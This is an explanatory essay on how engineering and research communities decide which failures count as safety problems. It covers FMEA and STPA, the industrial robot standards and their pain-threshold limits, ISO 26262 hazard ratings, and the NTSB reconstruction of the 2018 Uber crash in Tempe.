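# How research communities decide which failure modes count as safety problems

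## What it takes for a failure to count as a safety problem

Safety engineers try to predict how a machine or program could hurt people or cause some other serious loss, and then change the design to prevent it. For that they need a list of failures to prevent, and every such list leaves something out. If a robot arm in a factory swings into a worker and breaks a rib, that is a safety failure by any standard. But an arm that never touches anyone could still hand over parts at a pace that wears out a worker's wrists over two years. The wrist injury may well be worse than the broken rib, yet the committees that limit how hard a robot may press against a human body wrote those limits for arms that hit people. The wrist injury may be left to the company doctor or the personnel department, or nobody may deal with it.

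A few terms recur across the fields that make these lists. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system departs from what it should do, such as a brake sticking or a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Harm is the damage that a person, a group or a society suffers. A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, so an unguarded press is a hazard even when nobody is near it. Severity is how bad a harm is, and engineers usually score it for a single event. An evaluation is a planned test of a system against a defined failure, and a benchmark is an evaluation standardized enough for different teams to repeat it and compare results. These lists matter so much because nobody can run an evaluation for a failure that nobody has defined.

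### Listing failures and ranking them

The best-known procedure for listing and ranking failure modes is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. Histories of it usually start with a US military procedure from 1949, though formal versions spread through aerospace only in the 1960s. In the version many manufacturers use today, a team goes through a machine by part or by function and writes down each way it could fail and what would follow. The team then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, occurrence (how often the team expects the failure) and detectability, where a high score means that checks will probably miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores, ranks the failure modes by the result, works on those at the top, and scores again after the fixes.

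The later military version, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), instead required contractors to put each failure mode in one of four categories according to its worst potential consequence. The top category was for failures that could kill someone or destroy a weapon system, and the bottom one was for failures that would only require an unscheduled repair. Contractors had to deal with the top two categories first. They considered frequency in a separate step, the criticality analysis. In a comment on a Quality Digest article (2024), Richard Harpster recalled that the military cancelled the standard as ineffective in 1998 without replacing it, and said that some military customers still ask for it.

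Ranking problems by their worst case can give the opposite order from ranking them by total harm. Suppose a machine has two problems (the numbers are invented). About once in a hundred years of operation, the switch that should stop the arm when someone opens the gate fails with a worker inside, and the arm crushes the worker's pelvis. Recovery takes 2,000 days. About 60 times a year, someone who works beside the machine strains a wrist and has two days of pain.

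| Invented numbers | Crushing injury | Wrist strain |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 0.01 | 60 |
| Days of pain or disability per event | 2,000 | 2 |
| Days of pain or disability per year | 20 | 120 |
| Severity score | 10 | 3 |
| Occurrence score | 2 | 9 |
| Detectability score | 3 | 6 |
| Product of the three scores | 60 | 162 |

The crushing injury is a thousand times as bad as the strain when judged by the worst single outcome, but the strain causes six times as much total harm per year. The product of the scores also ranks the strain first, but that result is only barely trustworthy because the scores are ranks, not measurements. The strain happens 6,000 times as often as the crushing injury, yet its occurrence score is only four and a half times as high. If the team had given the strain a 2 for detectability, reasoning that a worker with a sore wrist will tell a supervisor, its product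 would have dropped to 54 and the crushing injury would have ranked first.

There is still a decent case for putting the worst outcome first. A crushed pelvis may never heal, while sore wrists usually do, and many people would refuse to add the two together. The total also depends on how much harm the accident is assumed to do. If it killed a young worker and took 45 years of life, it would account for about 164 days a year and rank first by both severity and total harm. Engineers also often know least about how frequently a very rare event happens, so a ranking that doesn't need that number has some appeal.

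The strain may never be entered in the table at all, which is a bigger problem than its rank. Under the 1980 procedure, the contractor first defined what would count as a failure, in terms of performance and allowable limits. Analysts then checked each item for typical conditions such as starting too early, failing to stop on time or losing output. A robot that keeps its programmed pace all day shows none of these conditions, because it is working. Contractors had to list whatever they left out of the analysis and give their reasons, but that rule applied to parts of the machine, not kinds of harm.

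### Choosing the losses first

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that any safety effort begins with an agreement on which losses to consider. A loss can be a death or an injury, but also damaged property, pollution or a failed mission. Leveson noted that many other approaches to safety had covered only death and injury. The customer usually decides which losses count, and sometimes a government does, though insurers, user groups and professional societies may also do so. A company that is free to build what it likes will consider liability and the cost of accidents.

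The resulting lists can be surprisingly wide. For a probe to an icy moon, engineers counted it as a loss if microbes from Earth killed any native organisms, and also if a later mission mistook those microbes for native life. Another of Leveson's examples is a robot for waterproofing the heat tiles of the Space Shuttle. Here minor human injury sits on the lowest of three levels, next to damage to the robot itself. One episode of wrist strain would belong there. An injury that needs medical attention and leaves lasting effects belongs one level up, so the same wrist moves up a level if someone counts two years of strain as one injury instead of several hundred sore evenings. (The sample policy that goes with the example still tells designers to eliminate or mitigate every hazard of human injury, large or small.)

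Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) turned the idea into a procedure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis, which engineers use to list what could go wrong. SAE, an engineering standards organization, has since made it a standard. Analysts first identify the stakeholders, find out what each of them values, and translate each value into a loss. Managers, regulators or customers may set the list of losses instead. Analysts should write down any loss that they deliberately exclude. The engineering starts only after this, when the team names the hazards, traces each one to a loss on the list, models who or what controls the system, and looks for commands that could bring the hazards about. If nobody names a loss at the beginning, no hazards are traced to it, however good the later work is. In one factory analysis described in the handbook, a team of eight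 leads and specialists from integration, engineering, operations and maintenance defined the losses at its first group meeting. The whole analysis took about 300 hours.

Starting from losses also brings in problems that no broken part causes. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them as designed. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. It argues that a good score on a fairness or safety benchmark is necessary but not sufficient, because the score describes only one component, the model, and accidents can happen even when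 every component meets its specification.

Leveson also limits what counts as a hazard. Designers can answer only for what they control. The designer of a chemical plant can prevent a toxic release but cannot choose the wind or stop people from building houses nearby, so "uncontrolled release" is a more useful hazard for that designer than "dead residents". Leveson does think someone should analyze the larger sociotechnical system, meaning the plant and the people and institutions around it, which would include zoning and evacuation plans. She also rules out any state that a system must be in to do its job. For air traffic control, two aircraft in the sky are a hazard only when they are too close together. By that rule, "the robot sets the pace" is not a hazard, because setting the pace is the robot's job. The hazard would have to be written as "the robot sets a pace that wrists cannot sustain",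 which requires knowing what pace wrists can sustain.

### Why a list takes the shape it does

Sociologists had studied such choices in other fields. Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) argued that researchers and lawmakers had framed drink-driving as a moral drama about one person, the "killer drunk", and that this framing reflected their ideas of moral order more than the effects of drinking. Gusfield did not deny that alcohol plays a part in crashes, but road deaths could be framed in other ways. Kroll and colleagues recall that Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers and ignoring the carmaker's role. The framing determines who has to act. Worn wrists can be blamed on a frail worker, a badly planned job or an unsafe robot, and only the last of these gives a robot designer something to fix.

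*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) describes how scientists set the boundaries of their work by contrasting it with something else. They do this to expand into a rival's field, to exclude rivals, or to protect their independence by blaming bad consequences on people outside the boundary. For example, the US National Academy of Sciences issued a report in 1982, when officials wanted to restrict publications that might help the Soviet military. The panel answered that university research was basic science and had contributed very little to the leaks, but the same report reminded legislators how much technology depended on that research. Gieryn did not accuse anyone of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied. He thought that specialties within science draw such boundaries too, and safety committees plausibly do the same. A robotics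 committee that classifies wrist strain as an ergonomics problem may have an excellent reason, since ergonomists know more about wrists, but the classification also frees the committee from having to deal with the problem.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), which builds on earlier work by co-author David Hess, examines research that social movements or civic groups consider worth doing but that nobody funds or finishes. One of its cases is a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. Regulators restricted a chemical only after calculating its particular risk in detail, and the chemical industry defended this approach on the grounds that each product's properties had to be examined. Greenpeace and a US-Canadian advisory commission replied that there were far too many such compounds for anyone ever to finish, and wanted regulators to treat them as a class.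 The choice between assessing each substance and assessing the whole class largely decided which studies anybody would do. Safety engineers also choose a unit when they score harm one event at a time. Frickel and colleagues present their findings as a tendency, based on four exploratory studies that rely mostly on interviews and observation, and leave open whether it holds across scientific fields.

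### Social, cumulative and relational harm

A list built around single injurious events is poorly suited to some kinds of harm, such as social harm, which falls on groups or institutions. Discrimination is the standard example. Kroll and colleagues cite a well-known case in which American health systems used a model to select patients for extra care. Its developers used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs without malfunctioning. Social harm also includes risk that someone shifts onto people who never chose it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, describes pupils at a Spanish school who used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls had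 never used the app, so safeguards designed to protect its users from harm could not have protected them.

Cumulative harm builds up from many events, each too small to count as an accident. The worn wrists are an example, since no single handover of a part injures anyone. An analyst who scores the severity of one handover will correctly rate it near the bottom of the scale.

Relational harm arises through a person's continuing relationship with a system, as when someone comes to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who spent months in a close relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI and died by suicide in 2024. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a test of individual messages can miss it. This kind of harm fits awkwardly into their own categories.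 They recorded the harm by its outcome, loss of life, and the relationship appears only under the failure mode, as overreliance or misleading humanlike design. Much of the material came from news reports and court filings, so the study cannot establish what caused the death. The coders also disagreed fairly often about failure modes. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions. They agreed least where the categories themselves are in dispute, for instance over whether a person had misused a system maliciously or merely improperly.

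## Industrial robots, 1979–2016: safety as injury by contact

The robotics community drew up its list of failures after a handful of deaths. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack where one-ton machines fetched parts, and one struck and killed him. The Michigan Court of Appeals later wrote that Williams had gone up to the third level to investigate a malfunction. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* gives a slightly different reason, that the robot was too slow and Williams was fetching a part by hand.

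Williams's family sued Litton, the manufacturer, saying that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers well and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lock-out system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Michigan's workers' compensation law shielded employers from such claims and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. Litton therefore paid for an accident that it blamed partly on the way Ford ran the plant.

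In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, Urada accidentally started the arm, which crushed him while colleagues who did not know the controls looked on.

In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), all of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), compared four deaths in Japan, one of them probably Urada's, with one in Michigan in July 1984. The Michigan worker had 15 years' experience of casting metal and had just taken a week's course on the robot. He went inside its reach while it was running, perhaps to clear scrap from the floor with an air hose. The back end of the robot pinned him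 against a steel pole, which the company had installed as a safety device to stop the arm if it swung out of control. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. He died five days later, although the medical examiner found no physical signs of a crushing injury.

The five deaths were similar. Experienced workers had gone in to fix something, and the robot had hit them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. Sanderson and colleagues thought the main factor in Michigan may have been the man's own behavior, but they also criticized the pole and the safety rail, which had gaps wide enough to walk through. They recommended a fence all the way round, with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. After the accident the company put up a chain-link fence.

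They also mentioned that the man had nicknamed his robot "Robby". They wrote that people who spend more time with a robot than with other workers might come to treat it as a teammate and pay less attention to the danger. They had a similar worry about boredom once robots took over the heavy work. In both cases they treated the worker's state of mind as a possible cause of accidents, but they did not discuss whether attachment or boredom could itself be a harm.

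Even the count of deaths depended on how people defined a robot, or on which cases investigators had heard about. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, published by NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, called the 1984 case the first documented robot-related death in the United States, which leaves out Williams's death at Ford. NIOSH may not have known about it. But Sanderson and colleagues quoted a definition of a robot as a reprogrammable, multi-functional manipulator, and a machine that only moves parts in and out of a rack might not have qualified. They asked manufacturers, users and agencies to agree on one definition so that injuries could be counted.

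### Putting the fence into a standard

The first American robot safety standard, R15.06, came out in June 1986 as ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*. The Robotic Industries Association (RIA), a trade group, developed it, as the group's president recalled in Robotics & Automation News' *RIA partners with OSHA and NIOSH to create unpronounceable robot group* (2017). The 1986 edition had 15 pages, and the 1999 edition had 75. The trade magazine ISHN summed up the approach: "People are kept safe by being kept apart from the robot system."

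A fence does not protect someone who has to stand next to a moving robot to program it, so a 1984 draft of R15.06 required a slow speed for any robot that could move dangerously. Sanderson and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet tested what speed was slow enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued its own robot standard, ISO 10218, in 1992. The 2006 revision, which Europe adopted as *Robots for industrial environments* (2008), set the slow speed at 250 millimeters per second to give a person time to step away or stop the robot.

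The same text defined hazardous motion as any motion likely to cause physical injury or damage to health. "Damage to health" could cover a worker's wrists wearing out over two years, and manufacturers had to look for hazards beyond those the standard listed. The detailed requirements, though, dealt with hazards such as exposed gears, power cuts and broken parts, and with safeguards such as emergency stops. They also required that no single fault in a safety-related part disable the protection. A robot that wore out a worker's wrists by handing over parts too fast all day could meet every one of these requirements.

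Standards like these had considerable force, though they were not laws. In Europe, a manufacturer that followed ISO 10218 could presume its robot met the corresponding requirements of the machinery directive. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Robotics* page says the agency has no standard specific to robots and refers employers to R15.06 as guidance.

RIA opened its drafting committees to "anyone with a direct and material interest" (Franklin, *From The Desk of Our Safety Director*), but voting members from companies needed their employer's backing to travel to meetings. ISO's drafts came from a subcommittee on industrial robots and needed approval from at least 75 percent of the national standards bodies voting. The two groups overlapped. Fryman (2005), in *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety*, described the R15.06 committee as the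 American "shadow" of the international one, and in 2012 R15.06 adopted the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

Workers had some influence too. In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, Anandan (2015) interviewed Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors. Taubitz recalled that GM and the United Auto Workers developed a new way to assess risk in the late 1990s, which later became part of the RIA and ISO standards. A team first lists the tasks people must do, including repairs, and asks how much power each task needs. At one plant Taubitz investigated, opening the gate shut off all the power, including power to a gauge inside that an operator had to set. A maintenance worker spent 40 minutes disabling the interlock, and the robot then started up with the operator in the cell, though she escaped serious injury. The new method accounted for workers' needs far better than a list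 of guards did, but the risk it assessed was still mainly injury by a machine.

Deaths remained rare. Anandan counted 27 in OSHA's incident reports from 1984 to 2013, and Hackaday reports at least 61 from 1992 to 2015. Many robot accidents happened during repairs, programming and other non-routine work, when people had to go inside the fence.

### Crash tests for robots without fences

By the 2000s, engineers wanted robots and people to share a workspace, so that a person could do the fiddly parts of a job and the robot the repetitive ones. Without a fence, the arm would sometimes touch someone, so the committees had to decide how hard a touch to allow. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 offered three alternative limits: a speed of 0.25 meters per second, a power of 80 watts, or a static force of 150 newtons (roughly the weight of 15 kilograms).

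Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, argued that these limits had no basis in biomechanics and were far too strict for blunt impacts. They worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which had developed a 14-kilogram robot arm for working alongside people and passed the technology on to the manufacturer KUKA, so they had some interest in looser limits. They supported their argument with tests at the German Automobile Club's crash-test center, where they drove the arm into a standard car-crash dummy at 0.2 to 2 meters per second. Every injury measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band used for cars.

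Next, the researchers let the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 meters per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 on the head. They programmed the robot to keep moving after a collision. They saw no injury and called this the "ultimate proof" of low risk, which is too strong a claim for a test on one person.

They then used a simplified dummy head to test industrial robots of 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. The Head Injury Criterion, which carmakers calculate from the acceleration of the head, was nearly the same for the two heaviest robots at the same speed. For someone whose head is free to move, being hit by a huge robot at 2 meters per second is much like running into a wall at that speed. The chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15 percent at 2 meters per second, and 3.6 percent for the largest robot at 3.7 meters per second.

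So the Head Injury Criterion, which was borrowed from cars and designed to separate life-threatening crashes from survivable ones, was of little use at ordinary robot speeds. On conservative assumptions, Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 meter per second could break most of the bones in the face, even though the criterion's value looked harmless. Heavy robots could kill a person who was clamped against something. Even the light arm, when almost fully stretched out, could exert dangerous force on a trapped head unless it detected the collision and backed away.

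In later tests reported in *The DLR Crash Report*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues ran heavy robots into a dummy at more than 4 meters per second and found potentially lethal chest compression even when the dummy was free to move. They proposed a standard crash-test protocol for robots, similar to those for cars. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011) noted that measures of force and head acceleration still did not account for bruises and cuts.

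### Measuring where pain begins

The committees lacked the accurate data they needed to set limits at the point where slight injuries begin. Collecting it would have meant injuring volunteers, and pain was easier to study. Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is the DGUV, had already drafted recommendations for collaborative workplaces. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, these became the basis for ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots.

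The DGUV also paid for the study behind many of the specification's limits. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how a machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin with steadily increasing force until the person pushed a button to signal pain. The researchers did this at 29 places on the body, in three rounds.

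Pain thresholds varied widely between people. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives a median of 15 newtons at the chewing muscle, but a tenth of the subjects felt pain at 9 newtons or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 35 and 102. Where to set a limit for robots within this range is a choice, because a limit at the median would let the robot hurt half the people in the study.

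The plunger left 16 bruises on ten people in 12,047 measurements. All the bruises appeared in the second round or later, which is weak evidence that repetition matters, but far too little to base a limit on. The researchers concluded that the pain threshold was a safe limit for clamping and pressing on healthy people, and warned against applying it directly to people who were ill.

This made the definition of safety stricter, though it still covered only contact. The DGUV says that contact at this level counts as an unpleasant event and not as an injury, so the new limits ruled out some contact that left no mark.

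### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

The specification separates two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps part of the body against something. In transient contact, the body can recoil. For transient contact, the specification turns a permitted force into a permitted speed:

permitted speed = permitted force ÷ √(combined mass × body stiffness)

The combined mass is the mass of the body part times the mass of the robot, divided by their sum. It is always less than either mass. Stiffness is the force needed to press the body in by a given distance. The specification defines the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying.

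The formula follows from treating the body as a spring between two masses. The collision's energy is half the combined mass times the square of the speed. If all of it goes into compressing the spring, it must equal the square of the peak force divided by twice the spring's stiffness. Solving for the speed gives the formula.

Suppose a robot bumps into someone's chest. The permitted force is 200 newtons, the chest's stiffness is 20,000 newtons per meter, the body's mass is 40 kilograms, and the robot's mass is 10 kilograms. These are invented round numbers, not the specification's chest values.

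1. The combined mass is 40 × 10 ÷ 50 = 8 kilograms.
2. Multiplying by the stiffness gives 160,000, and the square root of that is 400.
3. The permitted speed is 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5 meters per second.

If the robot's mass were 40 kilograms instead of 10, the permitted speed would fall to 0.32 meters per second. It would never fall below 0.22, however heavy the robot was. Halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed, so the speed limit depends heavily on where the committee sets the pain threshold. Padding lowers the stiffness of the contact, which allows a higher speed.

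The same model explains why clamping is much worse. Haddadin and colleagues used a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per meter for the upper jaw and a breaking force of 660 newtons (0.66 kilonewtons). The table compares the results of their clamping simulations with the force on the jaw at 2 meters per second when the head can move, calculated here for a 4-kilogram head.

| Robot | Effective mass at the point of contact | Force, head free | Force, head clamped |
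|---|---|---|---|
| DLR light arm, 14 kg | 4 kg | 0.9 kN | 1.2 kN |
| Small industrial robot, 54 kg | 12 kg | 1.1 kN | 2.2 kN |
| Medium industrial robot, 235 kg | 67 kg | 1.2 kN | 5.1 kN |
| Large industrial robot, 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 1.3 kN | 23.6 kN |

At this speed, all four robots could break the jaw even if the head were free to move. To stay below the breaking force, the light arm would have to move no faster than about 1.5 meters per second, and the largest robot no faster than about 1.0. A limit based on pain would be much lower.

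### What the gauges measure

ISO/TS 15066 gave engineers limits and calculations but no specific guidance on how to test whether a robot met the limits, as the Belgian research center Sirris noted when Denmark proposed an international document on test methods. Other groups had already started work on testing. A technical report from the Robotic Industries Association (2018) defined a "pressure and/or force measurement device". A protocol from the European project COVR (2021) explains how to check whether a robot that clamps part of the body stays within the limits. The devices contain springs that simulate the stiffness of the body. Because the springs do not always match the body region being tested, DGUV (2022) published a guideline for converting the readings. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested over 100 more people with a pendulum and a pressing device to produce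 limits for all 29 body parts.

A factory could now measure whether an arm pressed too hard on a finger. But the gauge gives the same reading whether the arm touches someone once a year or 2,000 times a shift, and the speed formula has no term for how often contact happens. The gauge gives no reading if the arm never touches anyone, even if the worker has to hurry to keep up with the arm, fears it, or has grown attached to it. A careful assessor could still have mentioned pace or stress in a risk assessment, years before injuries in robotic warehouses drew attention to them, but would have had no limit to compare them with and no device to measure them.

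The committees had defensible reasons for keeping to bodily injury. The DGUV wanted physical criteria "against which tests can be performed", and force and pressure met that need because two laboratories can press the same spring and compare their readings. Fear is harder to standardize, and even pain thresholds varied several-fold between healthy adults. The force and pressure limits were also new, and ISO said in the 2016 specification, since absorbed into ISO 10218:2025, that it expected them to change. The committees were still unsure how hard a robot could safely press on a person's chest, which partly justified leaving out harms such as loneliness.

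The committees also had to consider who could fix a problem. Control Design's *ANSI/RIA R15.06 in Revision* explains that ISO writes its machine safety standards for suppliers, not users, which is why the American and Canadian versions added requirements for users. ISO had applied the same reasoning in 2006 when it assigned noise to the part of ISO 10218 on complete systems rather than the part on the robot itself, because the robot alone is not the finished machine. Pace depends even more on the buyer, who decides how many parts an hour the line should produce. This is a good reason not to make the robot's designer solely responsible for worn wrists, but a weaker reason to have no limit on pace at all, since the committees could have assigned pace to another part of the standard, as they did with noise.

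Even when safety meant only preventing bodily injury, a robot's designer could not guarantee it alone, because the assessment had to cover the whole application, including the tool. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reported that when Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots introduced the 2016 specification at an RIA conference, she asked whether a weak, force-limited robot would be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife.

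### Mental stress and "ethical harm"

The first wider definitions of safety were written for robots outside the factory. ISO 10218 excluded robots for healthcare, service and consumer use, so ISO wrote a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482 (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, devices that help people move and robots that carry people. Their users may be old or ill, and they have no employer to train them or fence off the robot.

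ISO 13482 includes mental stress among its hazards, together with physical strain and bad posture. As with any other hazard, the manufacturer must first try to eliminate it through design, then add protective measures, then warn the user about what remains, and check the result. A designer might, for example, change how a robot approaches someone in bed if its movements frighten them. The standard has no agreed limit for stress comparable to a permitted force, so two manufacturers could reach different but defensible conclusions about the same robot.

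BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016, went much further by defining ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. Its examples of ethical hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction to a robot and loss of jobs. The procedure comes from ordinary safety engineering. Designers identify the hazards, assess the risks, take measures to reduce them and check whether the measures worked, for instance by trying the robot with users.

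BS 8611 is a guide, however, so designers do not have to follow it. It also sets no pass/fail threshold for robots. A designer worried that people would become too attached to a companion robot could now record attachment as a hazard and test the robot with users, but would still have to decide how much attachment was too much.

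## Automated driving, 2011–2022: from broken parts to wrong decisions

Unlike the robot committees, carmakers started by worrying about faults in electronics and software. By 2011 electronics helped to control a car's brakes, steering and throttle, so a short circuit or a software bug could kill someone. That year ISO published ISO 26262, a standard on functional safety, which covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. A malfunction means that something in the car fails or does what its designers did not intend. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health.

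*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this chain of definitions and points out that it assumes a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

### Rating a hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, whereas the occurrence score in FMEA describes how often the malfunction itself happens. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and a high score means the driver and other people nearby could hardly avoid the harm.

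Together the three scores give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Higher levels require more stringent development work. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard presents the levels in a table, but when all three scores are at least 1, the level depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives no level.

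Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard at 120 kilometers per hour on a busy motorway.

1. The car behind may hit it at a speed that kills, so severity is S3.
2. Driving fast in traffic is an everyday situation, so exposure is E4.
3. The driver behind has very little time to react, so controllability is C3.

The sum is 10 and the level is D. If the car braked gently enough for most drivers behind to cope, controllability would be C2 and the level would be C. Some manufacturers count braking as unintended only above a minimum deceleration, such as 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity).

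Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, also rated unintended braking D. Working at a research center of the US Department of Transportation, they drew up 201 driving situations and gave each hazard its worst rating across them, as the standard requires. Some of the scores were a matter of opinion. For unintended acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic, one analyst chose C2 and another C3, which changes the rating by one level, and they never agreed. The method can also give a deadly failure a modest rating. People may die if a fault disables stability control during an emergency swerve, but one such case was rated only B because drivers seldom swerve like that.

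The natural test for this kind of failure is fault injection. Engineers cut a wire, short a connection or corrupt a value in memory, then check that the system detects the fault and puts the car into a safe state. Becker and colleagues listed possible causes of unwanted braking that would translate almost directly into such tests, including broken connections, a firmware crash and an error in the logic that chooses between conflicting commands. But they recorded two failure modes and no faults for the brake pads and drums, because the only causes they had found were mechanical and ISO 26262 does not cover mechanical faults.

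These limits were sensible for a car with an attentive driver. A brake controller doesn't need to recognize a pedestrian, because the driver does that, and engineers can repeat a test with a cut wire as often as they like. The limits made much less sense once software took over watching the road. Even the controllability score was based on the assumption that someone could react, which Koopman and Widen considered a potential problem for cars with nobody in them.

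### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

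The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 miles per hour. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
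| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted where an object would go from its classification and its previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it treated someone who had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds as a new object. It had a built-in prediction that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, but none that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

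With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency. To avoid the collision, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's limit of about 0.7 g. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because they feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They were guarding against much the same hazard that Becker and colleagues rated D. When the delay ended, braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

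The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber had set it to switch off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

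The operator had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

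Uber knew that people sometimes crossed in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians and had been trained to deal with them. Uber relied on the operators to handle this danger and made no provision for it in the software.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Most of the NTSB's findings concerned Uber, though its choice of probable cause may recall Nader's complaint about the car industry. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay and went back to two operators.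 The city replaced a decorative brick path on the median, which had looked like a place to walk, with rocks.

### When the car works as designed

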